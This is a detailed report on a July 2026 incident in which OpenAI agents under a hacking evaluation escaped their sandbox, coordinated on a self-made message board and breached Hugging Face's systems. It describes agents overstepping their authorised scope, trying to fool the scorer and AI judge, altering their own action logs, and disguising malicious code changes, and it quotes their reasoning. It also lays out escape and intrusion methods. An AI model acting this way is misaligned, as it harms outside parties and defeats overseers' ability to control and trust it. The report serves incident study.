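# The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under cybersecurity evaluation

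## The evaluation, the models and what the two companies disclosed

In July 2026 a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. No person steered the attack. The models were running as agents, each in a loop with tools such as a command line, so they could take many steps on their own. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's site, gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that open accounts) and a limited amount of internal data.

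Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes Hugging Face as a start-up that hosts open-source models and datasets. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models, are datasets, so researchers often keep them there, some public and some private. The agents' guess that the site might hold material for their test was therefore reasonable. The test was ExploitGym, whose largest group of tasks comes mainly from an older benchmark, CyberGym. The material the agents copied included a private CyberGym archive.

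### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can turn a software flaw into an attack that gives control of the machine. A flaw often only crashes a program, and turning that crash into such an attack is much harder. Academics at Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions designed the benchmark. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to models.

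Each task gives the agent the source code of a vulnerable program and instructions for building it, the compiled program with its settings, an input that triggers the flaw, and a written description of the flaw. By default, the agent does not get the patch that later fixed the flaw, since a real attacker might not have it either. A second copy of the program runs on a separate target machine, which the agent may contact only as an unprivileged user. The target holds a flag, a piece of secret data that is generated for each run and that no legitimate request can reach. The agent has to attack the target, read the flag and submit it.

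To succeed, a run must submit the right flag and then pass a review by an AI agent acting as judge. The judge reads the record of the whole run and decides whether the attack used the flaw named in the task or an unrelated shortcut. The automated program that decides whether a run succeeds is called the scorer. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the humans on all 58, and the other on 56.

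The 898 tasks are all built from real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The models of spring 2026 failed most of them. With two hours per task and the target's standard defences off, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, passed 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 120.

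The same two models captured far more flags than that, 226 and 210. The difference comes from runs in which an agent took control of the target through a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had come across a better flaw nearby. More rarely, it had concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of capability, which it is, but they had also published evidence, two months before the breach, that frontier agents sometimes left the assigned path on this benchmark. They also warn that some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all.

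### The test environment as OpenAI intended it

OpenAI normally runs its models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block high-risk hacking work. It switched them off for these runs because it wanted to estimate the most the models could do. That reasoning is hard to fault as a matter of measurement, since a score taken with the classifiers on would reflect the classifiers rather than the model's ability. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and none of the remaining attempts got beyond looking around.

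The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products, and without "auto-review", a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect. It is much less obvious that a capability test requires removing these than removing the classifiers.

With the safeguards down, safety depended on the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which each agent worked. OpenAI gave every run in its research sandboxes its own container with a command line, Python and the means to install software, and controlled network access separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a monitored cache. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that the rule for its cyber benchmarks allowed network access only to install packages.

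Even that access was indirect. An agent that needed a software package was supposed to request it from the package server, not from the public registries where programmers publish packages. The server, an internal copy of a commercial product called JFrog Artifactory, fetched the package and kept a copy for later requests. Wang and colleagues had used a similar arrangement, a proxy that allowed connections only to a short list of package sources, partly for security and partly to stop agents from looking up answers on the web. OpenAI's version had the same aims. But its package server was connected to the internet, and many separate sandboxes could connect to it. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that server.

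### The two models

A model that the public has never used carried out most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an internal-only research prototype that a small number of staff used and that the company had no plan to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration among several agents, among other things. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts it at about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, which is sold to the public. The Sol agents in the test differed somewhat from the version customers get because, like the research prototype, they ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards.

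In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt count roughly 700 attacking agents. They attribute about 95% of them to the internal research model and about 5%, or some 35 agents, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities of advanced models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

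Of those 35 or so, one ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others read rows from private datasets. But according to OpenAI's report, the Sol agent reproduced a method that another agent had already worked out, and at least one of those that read data used a credential it found on a message board the agents shared. So the record shows that a commercially available model with reduced safeguards could carry this attack through, but not whether it could have found the way in by itself.

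### The disclosures in order

The public learned all this in pieces over six weeks, and several of the early pieces needed correcting.

Hugging Face published the first disclosure, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It wrote that an intruder had entered through its data-processing pipeline, reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and had checked its published software and found it clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had touched customer or partner data. It had concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous AI system ran the whole operation, but it did not know whose system it was. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an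 open model that had none. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI had turned down its own models' safeguards for a test.

On 21 July, OpenAI identified the previously unnamed intruder as "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. According to its post, the models were being tested on a cyber benchmark when they used an unknown flaw in package-handling software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from a production database. The post did not give the number of agents or mention any communication between them.

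A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI added a dated list of updates above the original text. The most important one concerned the "pre-release" model, a phrase that had suggested a product on its way to market. OpenAI now wrote that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also named Artifactory as the software with the flaw, and disclosed that during the incident the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends dated corrections because they preserve what a company knew and when, and argues that only a silent change would count as a failure. That seems fair, though readers who skip the updates will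 still find the words "pre-release model" in the body of the post.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, at about the same time; Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to it on 28 July as just released. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a long extract that explains how the timeline was compiled. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, largely from logs the agent had left on an outside machine it was using. They then matched these actions against Hugging Face's own records. The timeline divides the campaign into two stages. In the first, the attacker worked through other parties' systems to reach a launching point, which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian)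 identifies as an unsecured sandbox hosted at Modal, a cloud computing company.

Hugging Face estimated that the models spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI later reported that a Hugging Face machine first exposed internal secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The two companies worked from different logs, so their agreement gives the estimate some support.

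On 5 August OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a large security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the video to reconstruct the sequence of events, including how the company realised that its own models were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the talk was also where OpenAI first disclosed the message board, an unsanctioned channel that the agents had made for themselves on the package server. This changed the picture more than any of the July corrections, because Hugging Face's timeline had described "an autonomous AI agent" and most readers had pictured one or two.

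On 26 August, OpenAI released its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page one. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarised the findings: about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and some 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly.

OpenAI's report also dated the start of these events months earlier, to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. It dates the first message from one agent to others to 12 May, and the first use of the server to reach the outside world to 26 May. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server, and by late on 4 July their activity had knocked it out of service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that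 the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI is the only source for the earliest of those signals. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on the company's premises, and their brief was narrow. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July and says OpenAI chose it. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes April or May. For the period they examined, the investigators were satisfied that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions that they mark in the text.

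Dubach records OpenAI's statement from the summer that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. OpenAI's report supports this for the Hugging Face intrusion, but adds that on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents running another unreleased model from Astra's family used key material left behind on the package server to regain administrator access there. That model had been through different late-stage training, and its actions stayed within OpenAI's systems.

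### The AI Incident Database entry

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the event as *Incident 1604*, "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation". In the description, the models "allegedly" reached production systems and accessed test solutions. By October this wording was more cautious than the facts required, because both companies had published detailed accounts of the compromise. The entry names OpenAI as developer and deployer, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties.

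The editors dated the incident to 11 July 2026. No early source gave a day, so they inferred it from Hugging Face's statement on 16 July, which described movement through its clusters "over a weekend". The Saturday before that statement was 11 July. OpenAI's timeline supports the inference, since it puts both the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face machine and the first command an agent ran on one of those machines on that day. If the incident is dated by the escape rather than the break-in, the date is 8 July, when agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt package server.

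The entry's editors have since noted that on 25 September researchers at a group called Parse published a reconstruction of the attack, with nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI replied that the findings matched activity it was already investigating. However, the entry's list of AI systems involved still includes an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", the description that OpenAI withdrew on 28 July.

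## How the agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems

### One package server for many sandboxes

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. On the night of 9 July, an agent broke out of its container, took full control of the host machine and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI reports that its network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by sending its requests through the package server.

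The package server was a weak point because its job was to fetch packages from outside, so any agent that could make it fetch something else had internet access. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request that the attacker has no permission to send.

OpenAI had also given many of its research workloads the same credential for the server. The agents needed it to install packages, but it let them leave files there too, so they built their first message board without exploiting a flaw. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI meant to isolate the agents fully from one another, and the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of them. With that many agents sharing a server and posting what they found, a flaw that only one in ten thousand could find was soon available to the rest.

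OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited in June and July, and JFrog has since issued fixes. The risk also depends on how a customer sets up the server. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog's release notes warn that an attacker could combine several of the repaired flaws into a critical attack if the server accepts users who have not logged in. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it on production systems. OpenAI does not say how it had set up its server, but the setting was probably on, because OpenAI's timeline shows the server issuing year-long access tokens to anonymous users on 9 July.

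### The warnings from May to July

An agent in a training run first tried to reach the internet through the package server on 8 May, and failed. By 26 May agents had succeeded, partly by using information that others had posted on the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI lists no response. The server kept running with the same shared credential for nearly six more weeks.

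On the same day, agents in an unrelated research workload reached the web through OpenAI's monitored cache. They found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, used them to create a repository, and set up a small web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. This happened more than six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected.

Leaving the package server as it was also meant that the internal research model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both available, as OpenAI's report confirms. Willison, working from OpenAI's Black Hat talk, dates the start of training for the new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June.

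On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of the package server by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. The server accepted a forged token and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. Within 25 minutes, the agents had created two administrator accounts.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open ports, a common way to look for machines to attack. The responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

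That advice looks like the most damaging mistake of the period. ExploitGym gives each agent its own target, and the package server was not one of them. The staff may still have taken the scan for normal test traffic, because a test of hacking ability sets off security alerts even when nothing is wrong. Agents first ran their own commands on the server on 29 June. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented this and the outage that followed.

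The outage happened late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, altered settings and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that somebody had compromised the server at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

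The replacement server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions that the agents had abused and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the token flaw to JFrog. That afternoon, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

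The rebuild had closed the holes that the agents used in June, but the new server still sat between the sandboxes and the internet, so the agents only had to find another flaw in it. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not see what it meant, although the responders of 27 June had identified it more than a week earlier. The people deciding whether to restart the evaluations apparently lacked this information, which would have been reason enough to keep them off.

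The replacement server lasted a week before agents took it over as well. On 13 July they used a flaw in how it processed software packages to run their own commands on it, then stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Agents had also found a way to attack other sandboxes through the shared server. Beginning on 9 July, they replaced a trusted benchmark image (a packaged copy of a test system) in its store with one they controlled, so that any workload requesting the original would have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload loaded it. The swap targeted OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

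### The intrusion, day by day

The agents began by getting hold of a machine outside OpenAI's network.

**9 July.** The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, who was running a public application for testing code against CyberGym. An agent posted instructions for exploiting it on the message board at 03:32 UTC. Five hours later, other agents were running code on the machine, and by the evening two agents had full interactive control of the customer's container. OpenAI says the application required no login, while Willison's notes on the Black Hat talk mention a weak access key. From the container, the agents could work on the open internet without going through OpenAI's network controls for each step. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face calls the machine a control, staging and exit point for the whole campaign, but adds that it had no direct network path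 to Hugging Face's clusters, so the agents still had to break into them.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the site. It checked that the accounts could publish material, then posted the credentials on the message board for other agents to use. The agent didn't need a flaw in Hugging Face's software to do this.

Hugging Face's servers open and process the datasets that users upload, so an agent with a user's credential could make a production server open a file of the agent's choosing. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server opened it and returned its own internal settings, including production credentials. These were on the message board by 05:04.

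At that stage the agents could read some of the server's files but could not run anything on it until 16:07, when an agent used a code-injection flaw in the same data-loading software to run a command. Hugging Face had described both flaws in its first disclosure as ways of executing code. It corrected this in its later timeline, explaining that one flaw exposed files and the other let the agents run commands. OpenAI's account matches the correction.

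The agents then installed a small control program on the servers they had compromised. They sent it commands and collected results through a public dataset on Hugging Face, so much of the traffic went through Hugging Face's own service. That evening, one agent moved from a compromised worker (Hugging Face's term for a machine that processes datasets) to the production machine that hosted it, where it gained root access, or full control.

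Around midnight on 12 July, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 destinations connected to Hugging Face's system for managing its clusters, which are groups of machines run as one. Agents then created their own workloads in two connected clusters, and one of these workloads had access to the files of the machine it ran on. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

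The agents also found the private CyberGym files they were looking for. One agent used key material stolen from Hugging Face to forge an access token and downloaded a private 731 MB CyberGym file. Another workload took a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and stored them in a public dataset. Late that evening, agents used a stolen network key to connect the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's private company network, and got past the protections around Hugging Face's source code.

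Shortly after midnight UTC on 13 July, the agents copied four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, which triggered automated checks. The proposal was closed without being accepted, and no part of the change reached production. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day.

### The damage at Hugging Face

When Forlini (2026) compared the companies' accounts in late July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, OpenAI had published little to check Hugging Face's figures against. OpenAI's August report made a proper comparison possible. Besides the 41 workers, the source code and the benchmark files, it lists stolen credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company network, code repositories and the staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys for outside services.

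In the summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face reports that the intruder reached no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The intruder also read operational data about search queries to the dataset server, but no other customer records. Hugging Face found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages were affected.

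OpenAI's account largely agrees with this, but some details are hard to match. OpenAI describes one agent that read ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset and another that copied a small number of private rows into a public dataset. It does not name the datasets, so it is unclear whether they are among Hugging Face's five. OpenAI also writes that the research model accessed Hugging Face's staff messaging system, which Hugging Face's summary does not mention. The agents held valid credentials for that system, but OpenAI does not say whether they read any messages.

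Even the extent of the administrator access is unclear. OpenAI describes the access behind the list of 54 destinations as both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", but an intruder with read-only access can only learn how a cluster is laid out and perhaps collect secrets from it, not change it. The workloads that agents created on 12 July are better evidence of control, because creating them required the power to make changes.

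Hugging Face said it found no tampering with public models and datasets, but agents did write to public dataset repositories, which they used to store stolen files and pass commands. OpenAI says at least one of these was an existing repository that they repurposed. This is compatible with Hugging Face's finding if nobody else relied on the repositories. Dubach makes a similar point about the software supply chain, arguing that the intruder could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped. For example, the agents could write to the code repository altered on 13 July, even though the change went no further.

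The agents further exposed the stolen material by storing it in public, where other people could copy it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which a security vendor wrote from its own monitoring data, describes two public repositories the agents used for storage. The vendor catalogued 544 files and other objects there and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files whose contents were largely intact. The uploads covered about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign, starting at 17:01 UTC on 11 July. A vendor has an interest in making its discovery sound important, but if the catalogue is accurate, at least one outside party had copies of material from the breach, so the exposure went beyond what the agents themselves obtained.

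A replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* lists 17,613 recovered actions. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures that add up to the same total: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Almost 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, and OpenAI dates the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to the same day.

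The total is best read as a minimum because most of it comes from the relay machine's logs, and agents also reached Hugging Face by other routes, including the package server and a public screenshot service. OpenAI's report gives no comparable total. The figure is also a poor measure of harm, since a single action might be a failed guess or the theft of a repository.

### Modal's customer and "Organization 1"

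The relay machine caused some early confusion about whether Modal itself had been breached. Modal said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer's code had a vulnerability and that Modal's own infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". According to OpenAI's report, the agents had full control inside the customer's container but did not break out into the rest of Modal's platform. The intrusion was still serious for the customer, because the agents used the container for several days to forward requests, query outside services with exposed credentials and publish results.

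OpenAI's July update understated this, probably unintentionally. It listed an outbound relay among the four accounts that the models had entered with exposed credentials. That relay was probably the Modal customer's application. The agents exploited a flaw in the customer's software and took control of the container, which is more than logging in with a leaked password.

The other main third party runs a platform for storing software packages and images. OpenAI does not name it and calls it Organization 1. The agents found a user's credential for the platform in a public archive of pasted text. Between 9 and 13 July they used that user's account to store stolen credentials, responses from Hugging Face's systems and the files they needed for their attacks on OpenAI's package server. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent also added a label to an existing repository on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence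 of damage to Organization 1's own systems or data beyond the use of that account.

OpenAI says that the two remaining accounts did not help the agents compromise Hugging Face. The agents also made heavy use of free public tools, such as sites for sharing text and files and for taking screenshots of web pages. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI found no break-in at any of these sites. The agents used them as any visitor could, which would have made the traffic harder to recognize as an attack.

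## Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

### How METR and Redwood worked

Most of the evidence about the agents' reasons comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their two main sources were the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covers one agent's run and includes its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

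The first transcripts were a poor sample. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, but when the investigators checked messages about the attack, most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for runs that had used the board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in the new set.

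Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far more than three people could read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, therefore did most of the reading. It sorted the transcripts by behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to check and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. They never caught Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

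These limits affect some findings more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board comes from a text search, so it does not depend on Sol's judgement. The count of about 700 attackers depends on which transcripts Sol classified as showing an attack, though breaking into a company's servers leaves fairly plain traces. The findings about motive and concealment are the weakest. If Sol interpreted the agents' behaviour too charitably, there was more deception than the investigators reported.

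They also could not run experiments on the internal research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That ruled out the obvious test of giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still attacked anyone. OpenAI's terms also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source on it.

### The agent that started the message board

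An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task, started the main message board. On 8 July, while searching the package server for anything that might help, it found that it could create folders there. Seven hours later it had concluded that its task was impossible. The flaw it had to use affected only data that the program threw away, so it could never lead to the flag. By then the agent had also noticed other agents using the same server, and it realised that folder names could carry messages. At around 23:00 UTC it posted a request for ideas.

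A smaller board had been running elsewhere on the server for about five hours, but this one grew much faster. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent reasoned when it found the board. Wijk and colleagues report that in about four hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and confirmed that they could produce the correct flag for any task.

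OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents had also read about the AI judge in the ExploitGym paper, and they concluded that the scorer would reject a correct flag unless the transcript showed a legitimate attack. OpenAI had not turned that check on, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check.

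On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. It asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. The agent that started the board therefore also seems to have started the search that ended in the break-in.

Soon afterwards, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research", decided to hand over its work, and sent the agent a file of notes. Wijk and colleagues call the successor PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

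The agents developed rules as they went. They claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off on changing them, and announced plans so that anyone could veto them. Some of this worked well. One agent waited through an announced countdown before replacing a missing file, and the file's owner later thanked it. Another agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered.

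Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Agents on the board wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer, and an agent could help find out only by ending its run. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One reluctant agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues think this kind of cooperation achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone, but the agents on the board never found a general way past the scorer in the period they studied.

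On 11 July an agent showed that Hugging Face's servers would disclose their own files, and most of the agents on the board then joined the attack. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when the method was confirmed, and the share quickly rose above 90%, though some may have joined only briefly. By that afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

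At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Sol had identified as the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they do not know. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents more than a day later.

### What the agents knew

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but then justified continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

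The investigators do not say what percentage of agents reasoned this way, because they searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty excerpts of reasoning word for word, and they paraphrased the others. But they found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, which makes an honest misunderstanding unlikely.

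At least one agent declined to take part. It saw that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided to stay away. Others took part but ruled out certain actions. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, though it kept using its stolen access. Another found email credentials in the hijacked container at Modal and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. That agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. It evidently considered some actions off limits, but not breaking into a company's servers.

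No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, but none of them looked for a way to do it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw nobody to report to. "We can notify? No user", one reasoned after finding exposed secrets.

A later experiment, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), rebuilt parts of the incident and gave agents an impossible task, a note that the solutions were on Hugging Face, and a message board that already held ways to reach the internet. The agents hacked systems outside their task at very high rates and rarely expressed ethical reservations. When asked to reflect afterwards, they recognised that they had cheated and that this was wrong. The setup gave them much of what the July agents had to find for themselves, so the results are evidence of their willingness to use a way out, but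 not much evidence of their ability to find one.

### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for test solutions, and repeated this in its August report, writing that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

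To test this, the investigators had Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment and label every motive it found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
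| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol also chose a main motive for each agent. It judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and that about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of runs. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. The two leading motives overlap, because a record of somebody else's run might show both how to solve a task and how the scorer treated the attempt.

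On these counts alone, OpenAI's version would be about as defensible as METR's, but the agents' situation favours METR's. They could already produce the right flag for any task, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. An answer key would have been nearly useless to these agents, who thought they needed information about the scorer instead. Stolen solutions would still have helped an agent with a hard but solvable task, which may explain some of the 30%.

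PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the ExploitGym targets, and assigned agents to find out. They found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

OpenAI initially said that the agents were looking for solutions, and it was still giving this explanation on the day that METR published its finding that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's initial account with this finding, which makes it look as if further evidence settled the matter. OpenAI's August report describes agents trying to convince the scorer that they had not cheated, but it doesn't connect this with the decision to attack Hugging Face.

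The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is trying to defeat a check on its conduct rather than skip the work by stealing answers. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents altered the record of their own actions in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its scorers and monitors. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool automated checks and showed little interest in deceiving people. The clearest exceptions were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

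### Impossible tasks and long budgets

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" produced by an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages that led other agents astray. It also describes habits the models learned in training.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model OpenAI has tested, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

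An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the benchmark's designers, who think 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. The two figures may be compatible because OpenAI did not check which flaw an agent had used, so its "correct" answers may include flags that agents captured by another route.

An agent with a solvable task may finish early and leave, while one with an impossible task keeps running and has more time to find the board. Some of the gap between the two must come from this. But OpenAI also set how much reasoning each agent could do, in some cases far more than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the board. Since the agents did not choose their budgets, this comparison is cleaner than the one between tasks. It still doesn't explain why an agent with time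 to spare would break into things instead of reporting that the task cannot be done.

The role of the messages is less clear. They did spread the attack, since hundreds of agents joined after reading about it, but PHASEONE10841 was already looking for weaknesses in the package server before it knew other agents were there. The messages gave agents already trying to cheat a better way to do it.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) offers some support for both points. It set up a group in which half of the agents could not finish their work, and found that one configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. Perhaps agents that already have what they need see no reason to look for other agents. The July agents had no such line and built their own board, so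 the replication is better evidence about why agents use a board than about why they create one.

### Habits from training

OpenAI's account of training is the best reason to doubt that this was an outlier. The agent that tried to reach the internet through the package server on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet task. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files that the agent could not open. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

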